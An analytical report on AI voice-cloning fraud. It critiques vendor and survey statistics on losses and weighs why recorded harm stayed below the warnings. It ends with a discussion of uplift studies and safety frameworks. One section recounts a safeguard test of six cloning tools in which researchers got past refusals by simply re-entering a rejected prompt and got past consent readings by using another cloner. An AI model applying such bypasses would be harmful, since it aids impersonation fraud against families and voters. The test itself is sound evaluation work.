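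False reports distort a survey more when the crime is rare. If 1 per cent of respondents have suffered a crime and another 1 per cent falsely say they have, half of the reported victims are not real. A larger sample doesn't help, because it adds false reports and real victims in the same proportion. Rarity also leaves fewer victims to analyse. McAfee questioned 1,009 Americans, but only about 141 said they had experienced an AI voice scam. Its finding that 11 per cent of American victims lost between $5,000 and $15,000 is therefore based on at most 16 people.

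Victims may also be keener than others to answer a survey about scams. When a crime is rare, Florêncio and Herley show,

estimated rate ≈ true rate × (victims' response rate ÷ non-victims' response rate)

so if victims are five times as likely to respond, the survey will find about five times too many of them. This is a particular danger in opt-in panels, where people choose whether to join and which questionnaires to complete. Weighting the answers by age and sex doesn't remove it.

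In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should place any faith in the cybercrime surveys they examined. Shostack, whose book they quote in support, wanted to make a small exception for some surveys. One reasonable exception is a question about a common experience. For example, Lindberg reports that 82 per cent of Truecaller's respondents had ignored important calls or texts for fear of a scam, up from 59 per cent in 2024. A few careless answers would barely change that figure, though the panel could still be unrepresentative.

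The criticism partly applies to Gallup's survey too. Its average loss is nearly nine times the median, and Florêncio and Herley think that a ratio above about four requires a sample too large to be practical. That is a reason to trust Gallup's 6 per cent more than its $68 billion. But Gallup published the median and a very wide margin of error, so readers can see the problem.

Commercial interest adds to these errors even when no one invents an answer. A company can lead with the most alarming result or the broadest definition of "affected". In its document, McAfee recommends identity monitoring, which it sells, and Lindberg's article ends with a request to download Truecaller. Florêncio and Herley quote researchers who make the same complaint about law enforcement agencies, so official sources aren't necessarily neutral.

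### Deloitte's $40 billion

Deloitte projected in 2024 that, with the help of generative AI, American fraud losses could climb to $40 billion by 2027. It started from $12.3 billion in 2023 and described the growth as 32 per cent a year. The arithmetic is slightly off:

$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ = $37.3 billion

Reaching $40 billion would take growth of 34 per cent a year. Deloitte may simply have rounded up.

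IC3 recorded about $12.5 billion in losses to all internet crime in 2023. Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is 98 per cent of that total, so it can't be the cost of AI fraud. Deloitte gave each of IC3's 26 types of crime a score for "generative AI fraud risk" and assumed a growth rate for each, drawing on past trends and its own staff's judgement. The $40 billion is therefore a projection of total fraud losses, assuming criminals use AI, and Deloitte does not say how much of it AI would cause.

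Deloitte's forecast has been close so far if it is read as a forecast of losses from all internet crime. Its growth rate of 32 per cent a year implies $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025, and IC3 recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Deloitte's conservative scenario, which Biometric Update put at about $22 billion for 2027, already looks too low. If the forecast is read as covering only AI fraud, its 2025 figure is 24 times the $893 million that IC3 labelled as AI-related that year. Missed labels are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

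The growth rate is also not evidence that AI makes fraud worse. Losses reported to IC3 have tripled since 2021, and they grew by about a third a year between 2021 and 2023. Deloitte's main projection continues that trend at almost the same rate. Its three scenarios assume conservative, base and aggressive adoption of generative AI. Estimating how much AI adds to fraud would also require a scenario in which criminals didn't have it.

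Deloitte also gave an aggressive scenario in which losses from email fraud that uses generative AI reach $11.5 billion by 2027. IC3's total for all business email compromise was $3.05 billion in 2025. To match Deloitte's scenario, that total would have to nearly double in each of the next two years, and every case would have to involve AI.

### Resemble AI's $200 million

The claim that deepfake fraud cost more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025 comes from Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and software to detect them. Solberg (2025) collected 163 incidents from public sources for the *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*. Only 23 per cent, or about 37, were financial scams, and only 22 per cent of the deepfakes were audio. Sexual images made without consent were the largest category.

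Solberg does not list the losses that make up the $200 million. His timeline of major incidents gives amounts for four frauds: about $35 million taken by a Georgian telephone sales operation that advertised with fake celebrities, $1.2 million sent to a Brad Pitt impersonator, more than $60,000 sent to an Elon Musk impersonator, and £17,000 lost in a romance scam. These total about $36 million, so the other 33 or so cases would have to average about $5 million each to reach $200 million. None of the four descriptions mentions a call in the cloned voice of a relative or boss.

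The dates are a problem too. Resemble AI's *Deepfake Incident Report* (2025), which covers the second quarter, says the Brad Pitt impostor deceived his victim for over 18 months. The fraud became known in January 2025, so much of the money probably left her account earlier. The total seems to count losses by when the press reported a fraud. The second-quarter report also lists this fraud again among its own cases, now valued at about $850,000.

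Resemble AI's incident counts don't agree with one another. Its second-quarter publication reports 487 incidents, "a 41% increase" from 345 in the first quarter. Solberg had counted 163 for the first quarter, which would make the increase 199 per cent. Resemble AI's *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) gives 2,031 unique incidents for the third quarter alone, but the company's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* gives 1,567 for the whole year. The company may have improved its count by removing duplicates or tightening its definition, but then the quarterly figures should no longer circulate. The timelines also include entries that have little to do with deepfakes, such as a flight attendant's discrimination lawsuit and legal briefs with citations that a chatbot had made up.

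The annual total of $1.28 billion doesn't match the same page's breakdown, which puts corporate losses at $74.9 million and consumer losses at $1.34 billion, or $1.41 billion together. One consumer case accounts for $700 million, about half of either total. By Resemble AI's percentages, only about 12 corporate and 49 consumer cases included a loss figure. A total based on about 61 news stories and dominated by one of them is as fragile as the surveys that Florêncio and Herley criticised. Real losses could well be larger, as Resemble AI argues, but this total is not a sound basis for estimating them.

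### Surges of a thousand per cent

Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, reported in its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that deepfake attacks had risen by more than 1,300 per cent in a year, from one every two days to seven a day. That is a fourteenfold increase, which matches the percentage. Its press release (Pindrop, 2025) gave the same percentage but described a rise from one a month to seven a day, which would be about 210-fold. A Pindrop web page gives the year's rise in deepfake activity as 680 per cent.

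Seven attacks a day is about 2,600 a year, and Pindrop's data cover more than 1.2 billion calls over two years. Pindrop found that synthetic voices made up 0.33 per cent of calls in the last quarter of 2024, or 3,300 in every million. Fraud of every kind occurred in one call in 599, or about 1,700 in every million. If the two rates describe similar calls, at least about half of the synthetic voices were not used for fraud. Pindrop acknowledges that not all synthetic voices are malicious.

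Overall fraud against call centres has risen much less. Pindrop put the rate at one call in 638 for 2017, according to Biometric Update. The 2024 rate is only 7 per cent higher, although voice cloning improved enormously in between. Pindrop's customers may have changed over that period, which could affect the comparison. According to another Biometric Update article, Pindrop's chief executive was already describing "a dramatic spike in voice fraud" in 2018 and blaming advanced voice technology.

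Detection counts also grow when a company gains customers or improves its software. Pindrop trained its detector on speech from 120 synthesis tools in 2023 and 500 in 2024, so the newer version should catch fakes that the older one missed. The company forecast that deepfake fraud might rise by 162 per cent in 2025. It later reported a rise of 1,210 per cent in "AI-enabled fraud", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* (2026). Either the forecast was far too low or the second figure covers more types of fraud, since it includes automated voice bots.

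Companies that verify identities online publish similar percentages, but they mostly check faces and documents, so their figures are not evidence about telephone calls. One of them, Sumsub, published the widely repeated figure of a 1,740 per cent rise in North American deepfakes between 2022 and 2023. A rise from 5 cases to 92 and a rise from 5,000 to 92,000 both give that percentage. The projection in Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026), from another such company, Shufti, covers fake documents and synthetic identities.

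### The Consumer Federation's multiplier

The Consumer Federation of America doesn't sell protection, but it is suing Meta over scam advertisements and has its own reasons to draw attention to large losses. In July 2026 it estimated the true cost of AI-related crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion by multiplying the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1, rather than by measuring losses separately.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) derives the multiplier from a 2017 US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which 14 per cent of fraud victims had reported the crime to the police (1 ÷ 0.14 is about 7.1). The federation calls the result a floor because several other studies found lower reporting rates. But it also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26 per cent of people who lost money to an online scam had contacted law enforcement, a rate that would give a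 much smaller total.

The share of victims who report is also not the same as the share of lost money that is reported, as the federation admits. People report large losses more often, which makes the multiplier of 7.1 too high. But many of the 14 per cent will have reported to their local police and not to the FBI, which makes the multiplier too low.

Comparing dollar amounts avoids both problems. IC3 recorded $17.7 billion in online fraud in 2025, or $14.6 billion without business email compromise, which Gallup's survey of individuals wouldn't cover. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion is 4.6 times the smaller figure, with a margin of error that puts the ratio between 2.3 and 7.8. The comparison is inexact because Gallup also counted offline scams.

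| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | AI-related losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: 26% of victims contacted law enforcement | 3.8 | $3.4 billion |
| Gallup's total divided by IC3's | 4.6 | $4.1 billion |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics: 14% | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey: about 10% | 10 | $8.9 billion |
| FTC survey research: 2.6% of incidents reported to a government agency | 38.5 | $34.4 billion |

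A multiplier of 7.1 is plausible for unreported crime, but it is far from a lower bound. It corrects only for unreported crime, and it also scales up any cases wrongly attributed to AI. Most of the $893 million was investment fraud, so the $6.3 billion is not an estimate of losses from voice cloning.

The federation cites one survey as independent support. IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges, found that 30 per cent of adults had been scammed in the past year, with an average loss of $1,600. Across 267 million adults, that comes to $128 billion, close to the federation's figure of $119 billion for all online crime in 2024. But 30 per cent is five times Gallup's rate, so the agreement may be a coincidence between two weak estimates.

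When the Consumer Federation of America updated its work in July, it listed the $6.3 billion alongside a total of $148.2 billion. In its press release, the federation said that AI-enabled fraud had "added another $6.3 billion". That amount was not additional, because IC3's total already included the AI-related complaints.

### How the figures change as people repeat them

Accounts of Deloitte's projection began to change almost at once. Quartz (2024) described it as a projection of American "banking losses from fraud", although most of IC3's victims are not banks. Auto Finance News wrote that losses "tied to gen AI" would rise from $12.3 billion in 2023, counting nearly all of that year's recorded internet crime losses as AI fraud. Even a Deloitte brochure credits the estimate to a different Deloitte research centre.

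By March 2026, the year, the country and the meaning of the original statistic had all changed. Leo (2026), in *1 in 4 Americans Hit by AI Deepfake Voice Scams in 2026*, on the website of a company that checks suspicious phone numbers, gave worldwide AI fraud losses of $12.5 billion for 2025 and a projection of $40 billion for 2027, which Leo credited to Juniper Research. The FBI's actual figure for AI-related losses in 2025, published in 2026, was one-fourteenth of that $12.5 billion.

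McAfee's survey findings changed in similar ways as others repeated them. McAfee did not define "victims", and Entrepreneur chose the most alarming reading, reporting that one in ten people had received a message from a voice clone and that 77 per cent of them lost money. Leo turned the seven-country "one in four" into one in four Americans "targeted", although the American figure was 32 per cent and more than half of those respondents only knew someone else who had experienced a scam. He then described 77 per cent as an extraordinarily high conversion rate and offered four psychological explanations for it. In October 2026, when the survey was three and a half years old, CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) put the 77 per cent in its headline and credited it to another company's page of statistics.

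More authoritative sources repeated Resemble AI's $200 million figure. In *Deepfake scams cost $200M*, Miyachi, the co-founder of a detection company, wrote that "163 deepfake scammers" had taken the money, although most of the 163 incidents weren't scams. The World Economic Forum (2025) put the figure in the same sentence as Sumsub's 1,740 per cent, as if one company had measured both. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor (2025) cites a news article's mention of the $200 million as a sign of "realized harm". A reader who saw the figure in all three places might think that three organisations had confirmed it.

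Academic papers also repeat these numbers. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, describes McAfee's 85 per cent rating as the finding of "another experiment", directly after describing a peer-reviewed listening study. He presents Sumsub's percentages under the heading of epidemiological data, though he adds that better detection explains some of the rise. Müller and Choong cite Deloitte's projection as part of the evidence that cloned voices have already enabled fraud "at scale", and McAfee's survey as evidence that voice-cloning phone scams are widespread. Their listening experiment doesn't depend on either claim, but later authors can now cite a scientific paper for what began as a consultancy's forecast and an opt-in survey.

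### What vendors could show

Despite this criticism, vendor data can capture cases that official records miss. Official records contain only the frauds that someone noticed and reported, and almost nobody who keeps them has heard the call. Pindrop's software analysed the sound of 130 million calls. It can detect a synthetic voice that the employee on the line accepted, and it can count attempts that failed. Such data could be far better than a victim's recollection or a line in a complaint for measuring how often criminals use cloned voices against banks.

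To make its statistics usable, a company would need to publish how many calls it screened and how many it flagged, for the same customers in both years, along with the detector's false-alarm rate. The competition winner that Axios described had an error rate of 0.22 per cent. A detector that wrongly flagged that share of genuine callers would report 286,000 synthetic voices in 130 million calls even if there were none, which is two-thirds of the number that Pindrop's 0.33 per cent implies. Pindrop's detector may be much more accurate, and staff could find out by checking a random sample of flagged calls by hand. They could also record how many of the voices imitated a particular customer and how many matched no real person, since only the first group involves cloning. Customers' names could stay confidential if a university or regulator inspected the data.

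Survey companies could publish the full questionnaire, how they recruited respondents, the number of people behind each percentage, and the median and largest losses. They could also ask about a scam that doesn't exist. If 5 per cent of respondents say it happened to them, a 10 per cent rate for AI voice scams means much less. Resemble AI could simply list the 61 or so cases behind its annual total, with the date, amount and source of each, and whether the fake was a voice.

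## Explanations for the gap between warnings and recorded harm

Even the highest estimate of what Americans lost in 2025 to scammers who cloned a relative's voice is little more than 1 per cent of the country's estimated scam losses. Nobody has shown that a cloned voice changed the result of an election. There are five main explanations for why the recorded harm is so much less than the warnings predicted. More than one can be true, but the data could contradict any of them.

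| Explanation | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody counted the harm | Broad fraud categories rise, even if few victims mention AI | Broad categories stay flat while reporting habits hold steady |
| Fraudsters didn't need clones | Frauds by strangers grow at least as fast as frauds that use a familiar voice | Family and boss fraud pulls ahead once cloning is cheap |
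| Defences and warnings worked | Many attempts with clones, few successes | Safeguards are easy to bypass, or attempts are rare |
| The harm took other forms | Cloned voices are common in the frauds that grew | The growth began before cloning was cheap, or relies on text |
| The rise is still to come | Small figures climb quickly in the newest data | Years of cheap live cloning pass without a rise |

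### Harm that nobody counted

Most victims don't report scams, so total losses are certainly larger than recorded ones. But underreporting can't hide a steep rise in scams unless it also gets much worse. If one family impostor scam in ten reached the FTC in 2021, the 36,264 reports that year represented about 363,000 scams. If the true number had then tripled by 2024, the 34,377 reports that year would mean that the reporting rate had fallen to about 3 per cent. Reports of business impostors rose over the same period, so the fall would have had to be specific to family impostor scams. Shame might deter those victims in particular, but it would have deterred them in 2021 too.

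The FTC counts reports of family impostors whether or not anyone mentions AI, so victims' failure to recognise it wouldn't keep a rise out of the figures either. British figures for CEO fraud also include cases where nobody mentions AI, and those losses fell by more than half in 2025. Undercounting therefore explains much of the uncertainty about the size of the harm, but it doesn't explain why the figures show no surge.

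### Fraud without a clone

If ordinary impersonation already worked well, criminals had little reason to look for recordings of particular people. In that case, frauds in which the victim doesn't know how the caller should sound should have grown at least as fast as other frauds. The FBI's three-year comparison fits this prediction.

| Losses reported to IC3 | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
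| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $653 million | $929 million | +42% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +103% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |

Complaints about government impersonation more than doubled, from 14,190 to 32,424, though a fake tax official doesn't need to sound like any particular person. Business email compromise (BEC), where cloning a boss's voice should help most, barely grew. Family emergency scams are such a small part of confidence fraud that we can infer almost nothing about them from its growth.

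The comparison can't show how many of the remaining frauds used a clone. Even a conviction may not show whether a particular fraud did. A New York man went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, according to letters by Senator Margaret Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The letters rely on the victims' statements that the callers had used AI to copy their relatives' voices.

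### Safeguards at the cloning companies

Companies that sell cloning software could have limited the harm by refusing to copy people's voices without their consent. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether six popular tools would refuse. Its researchers made 240 attempts, trying to get each tool to produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight American, British and EU politicians. One statement claimed that bomb threats made it unsafe to vote.

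| Tool | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

The researchers judged for themselves which clips were convincing, and their group wants stricter regulation, but whether a tool blocked a request is not a matter of judgement. All 25 blocks came from ElevenLabs, which refused to clone the five American and British politicians but allowed the three from the EU. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed asked for a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, so the researchers made one with another cloning tool. Invideo AI at first refused the bomb-threat script for two of the politicians, but accepted it when the researchers entered the same prompt again.

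The safeguards were weaker than the 80 per cent average suggests, because a fraudster could choose one of the two tools, out of six, that produced a convincing clip every time. Newsday reported that ElevenLabs acknowledged it had more work to do.

Private individuals had even less protection than politicians. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) identified the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which accepted a ticked box or a similar declaration. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought users could easily get around it. Claburn reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers only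 for a name and an email address.

ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom it's me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. Such a block list can protect the people on it, but it doesn't cover private individuals whose relatives might be targeted.

No one seems to have independently retested these products since, but some newer systems still rely on the customer's word. *Alania-2*, from November 2026, describes a system that requires a live reading for its highest-grade clones but only a statement of consent for instant ones, and that doesn't yet watermark the audio. Anyone can also download an open model such as Qwen3-TTS and run it without a supplier. Company safeguards have therefore been too weak to explain why recorded harm is low.

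### Checks on payments and warnings to victims

Banks can sometimes freeze a payment after a cloned voice has persuaded someone to pay. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. One freeze in March also helped a city office in Oregon that sent more than $6 million to the same account in April. The receiving bank alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment. The FBI doesn't estimate how much the banks would have recovered without its help, and its team handles only a small share of complaints. Freezes also don't explain why only 135 BEC complaints mentioned AI, because they happen after the victim has been deceived.

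Investigators can intervene before a payment more easily when a fraud is slow. FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78 per cent of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that this saved them $226 million. A family emergency scam may be over in an afternoon, which leaves agents no time to contact the victim.

General payment controls protect against every kind of impostor, so they can't explain why BEC losses stayed flat while losses to government impersonators doubled. Explaining that difference would require a defence that companies have and private individuals lack, such as a rule that staff must confirm transfers by calling a known number. This rule should work even against a perfect clone. In 2019, the British energy director exposed his impostor by phoning his real boss, though only after the first €220,000 had gone. But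 a few cases like this don't show how much fraud such rules prevent. An insurer could estimate that by comparing claims from customers with and without the rule, provided it adjusted for careful companies being more likely to adopt one. Banks could test payment delays by introducing them for some customers before others.

The best evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from the role-play experiment with company secretaries, in which an automated caller succeeded 57 per cent less often against volunteers who knew of earlier attacks and had instructions to protect the information. But the volunteers had just read those instructions, and a news alert seen two years ago probably has a much weaker effect.

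### Why a warning that works can look false

A warning can prevent some of the harm it predicts. Suppose an analyst forecasts that criminals with cloned voices will defraud 1,000 companies next year, and companies respond by calling back to verify requests before they pay. Criminals make the 1,000 attempts, but 900 fail, and the police record 100 frauds. The analyst seems to have exaggerated tenfold, although the forecast would have been right without the warning.

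The police would also record 100 frauds if the analyst had exaggerated, criminals had made only 100 attempts and nobody had taken any precautions. Counting attempts would distinguish the two cases, because there were 1,000 attempts in the case where precautions worked and 100 in the case where the analyst exaggerated. Anyone who credits a warning with preventing harm therefore needs evidence of the failed attempts, or of greater harm to similar people who never heard the warning, because without it the same claim could be made for any failed prediction.

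Reports of family impostors fell in the year the FTC warned about scammers cloning relatives' voices. The warning may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because reports had already been roughly flat since 2021.

Cloning companies probably have some of the missing counts. In her letters, Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many unauthorised cloning attempts it had detected, how many it had caught before a clone was made, and how many users it had banned over scams. The answers would not cover open models or fraudsters who escaped notice, but a large number of blocked attempts would be evidence that defences mattered.

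### Harm that took other forms

Cloned voices may have caused harm in areas that received little attention, such as fake celebrity endorsements of investments. But AI-related complaints account for only 7 per cent of the investment fraud losses that IC3 recorded in 2025, and that share includes fraud involving chatbots and fake video. Most of the rest was cryptocurrency fraud, which typically begins with a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, moves to a messaging platform, and does not require a cloned voice at any stage.

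In testimony to the US Senate, Winters (2026) claimed more broadly that scam losses had "exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023. If AI had caused the increase, losses should have grown faster after that date than before. Losses reported to IC3 rose by about 145 per cent between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AI may still have added to the later losses, which might otherwise have levelled off, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

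Some harms don't appear in financial totals. IC3 received 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, more than the 626 about confidence and romance fraud, but the harassment and stalking complaints account for only $1.4 million in losses. *PRAC3*, a study of voice actors, includes one who discovered her voice in an advertisement she had never recorded, and another whose voice was used for pornographic scenes in a game modification (*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025)). Sharma and colleagues also list false product endorsements and fake calls that send emergency services to the wrong place. Nobody has counted these harms well enough to say whether they are larger than the predicted fraud.

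### Did researchers prepare for the wrong threat?

Raza argues that specialists in deepfake detection spent nearly a decade on fake videos of public figures while the harm came from sexual images made without consent and from scam calls. The evidence about what researchers studied is fairly strong, since fake videos of public figures were the subject of 71 per cent of the papers that addressed a particular threat and of 10 of the 13 most widely cited datasets.

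The 71 per cent figure is weaker evidence of what researchers feared than it seems. Software sorted the papers by keywords, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The "public figures" category also includes work on video of paid actors, because several standard datasets consist of it, so a paper can fall into the category without having anything to do with politics. Raza calculates that the share would still be about half if every doubtful classification were wrong.

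The evidence on harm from voice cloning is much weaker. Raza writes that the FBI has documented losses "in the billions" from fraud using synthetic media, that it began flagging such cases in 2022, and that complaints have since risen more than tenfold. But the FBI's AI label was new in 2025, and losses under it that year were $893 million across all types of crime. One year of data isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, so the FBI's figures can't support Raza's description of scam calls as the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss.

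Losses from AI-related BEC and confidence fraud together came to about $49 million. The figure would reach billions only if all BEC were counted as synthetic, which Raza's own appendix rules out. Raza also suggests that BEC totals include many unidentified cases of voice cloning. They may, but those totals rose by only 3 per cent in two years, so a large hidden increase in cloning would require a similar fall in other kinds of BEC.

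Raza responds to the objection that scam calls succeed through manipulation, not technology, by saying that voice-clone scams did not exist at their present volume before consumer cloning tools. That is bound to be true, since nobody can clone a voice without a tool. It shows that scammers use the tools, but not that victims lose more money as a result.

The argument about sexual images doesn't depend on any of this. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Raza is right that detection research neglected a serious harm, but that harm mostly involves images. Security specialists and journalists had described telephone fraud using cloned voices by 2016, so the wider public debate did not neglect it.

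### A rise still to come

The warnings may have been early. Convincing recordings have been cheap to make since about 2023, but live conversation in a cloned voice took longer. According to Hassan's letters, the security company NCC Group reported in September 2025 that people with limited money and technical skill could now clone voices in real time. Automated calling, which made cloning profitable in the earlier calculation, is also recent. Most of the fraud data stop at the end of 2025, so they may not yet show the effects of these changes.

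Recorded losses to distress scams may have nearly doubled in 2025, to about $5 million. Even if they doubled every year after that, they would not pass $100 million until 2030, so rapid growth could be under way now and still look negligible. The fall in British CEO fraud in 2025 is evidence against this, but one year in one country is too little to rule out a later rise.

The explanation that the harm has not arrived yet fits any data unless it specifies a date. IC3's next annual report should allow a first test, because it will be the second to use the AI label. If live cloning has started to matter, AI-related BEC and confidence fraud should grow faster than the same frauds without the label. Even then, some of the increase could come from victims becoming more likely to mention AI.

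### What best explains the fraud record

For fraud, the evidence favours the explanation that criminals mostly didn't need voice clones. This explains why impersonation by strangers grew, why figures for scams by callers posing as relatives stayed flat, and why scams that copied nobody's voice succeeded. Harm is also undercounted, but this affects its estimated size much more than its trend. The spread of clones into investment fraud probably accounts for some of the harm, but nobody has measured how much.

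The data can't show whether criminals didn't need voice clones or companies defended well against them, because either would keep BEC losses flat. The two explanations imply different numbers of failed attempts, which neither complaint files nor bank totals record. Defences are a weaker explanation for families, since anyone could use the tools and a frightened parent has no finance department to enforce a call-back rule. Growing public suspicion could still have caused many scam calls to fail without being reported.

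### What best explains the election record

In the spring of 2024, company safeguards were so weak that anyone could make a convincing voice clone of a leading candidate. Known cases in elections still remained few, so a shortage of tools can't be the reason. ElevenLabs blocked the cloning of British politicians but not French or EU ones, yet the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes in that year's British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. This comparison gives no sign that the blocking made a difference, though it is only a rough check because the counts include pictures and video and five other tools were available.

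The better explanation is that clones added little to what propagandists could already do. Misleadingly edited video was easier to make and more common, and changing votes is hard by any method. Some people also used clones to impersonate officials such as Marco Rubio in private messages, where a fake has to convince only one person.

Raza rejects the idea that detection research prevented an election disaster, for three reasons. Journalists, fact-checkers and investigators exposed the main fakes without relying on detection software. The big platforms don't report using detectors widely enough to have protected several national elections. And nobody has documented fakes that detectors suppressed and that would otherwise have done the damage. These are good arguments against crediting the software, but they don't show that warnings had no effect. Reporters and election officials may have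 reacted quickly to the Slovak recording and the Biden call because they had heard warnings about such fakes for years.

Legal deterrence is equally hard to assess. Nobody is known to have repeated the Biden call after the FCC's ruling and Steve Kramer's $6 million fine, but that could be because the penalties deterred imitators or because few people had wanted to imitate him. Harm could also still rise, and Raza accepts that the 2028 elections may look different from those of 2024.

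## What the case says about forecasting harm from other AI capabilities

Experts warned that people would misuse voice cloning. The software became as good as they expected, but the recorded harm was small or took other forms. It would be too simple to conclude that governments should discount similar warnings about other AI capabilities.

Almost none of the experts said how much misuse to expect, so nobody can calculate how far the harm fell short of their predictions. The software did become convincing, but cheap live cloning came too late to affect most of the fraud data. The number of reported family impostor scams stayed flat, which is good evidence against a surge. But the size of the harm is very uncertain, and nobody has measured how much voice cloning adds to what scammers could already do.

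The evidence supports the narrower claim that convincing voice clones caused no visible surge in fraud. The most likely reason is that criminals could already impersonate people well enough without them, and other steps in the fraud limited how much they could steal. The lesson applies to another AI capability only if people can already do the harmful task well enough without it and other steps limit the harm.

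### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for judging how much a technology adds to existing risk. They designed the steps for AI models that anyone can download, but the steps also suit voice cloning.

| Step | Applied to the cloned voice of a relative |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Gangs phone parents and grandparents; they need a recording, a number to call and a way to collect money |
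| Existing risk | Callers already posed as crying grandchildren, and victims reported losing $41 million in a year by 2018 |
| Existing defences | Ringing the relative back, and bank checks on payments; both work whatever the voice sounds like |
| Evidence of added risk | Reports fell by 8 per cent from 2022 to 2024; no experiment has compared a clone with an actor |
| Ease of defending against it | Families can agree a code word, but nobody can recall open cloning software |
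| Uncertainty and assumptions | How many callers used clones, and whether reports would otherwise have fallen further |

Most early warnings only described the threat. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven misuse analyses and found that two covered all six steps at least in part, including a 2019 analysis by Ovadya and Whittlestone. But none of the steps requires a number, so even a complete analysis can lack an estimate of the size of the harm.

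Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues considered the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, but considerable for sexual images made without consent. Such ratings can go out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had used downloadable models to find security flaws, and they rated that risk low on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They also acknowledged that the framework can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

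### What uplift studies and company frameworks measure

Uplift trials compare how well volunteers do a task with and without AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says these trials "directly operationalize the concept of marginal uplift". They measure only a change in the success rate, usually for just part of an attack, and not the other two terms in the earlier formula, attempts and average loss.

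The result depends heavily on which part researchers test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one OpenAI model had by early 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

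Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Three core tasks modelled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Pooling results across tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is likely, but the results are also consistent with no benefit.

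Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the wet lab results came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists predicted 40 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16 per cent. These groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that general forecasting skill beats knowledge of the subject.

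The same forecasters estimated how much laboratory success matters for actual harm. They put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, at 0.3 per cent. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at the laboratory task, they would raise this to 0.7 per cent, little more than double.

The 2025 result may already be too low for current models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift, while a later one found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

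The choice of baseline also matters. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether novices planned a biological attack better with Beam than with Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither gave novices material uplift, though the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense when deciding whether to release it, but small increases can add up. If ten successive models each raised the success rate by 10 per cent over the last, the rate would rise 2.6-fold even though each comparison looked reassuring.

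Company safety frameworks also focus on ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. For AI past that threshold, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. A developer can make this argument about uplift without giving a number of attackers or a probability.

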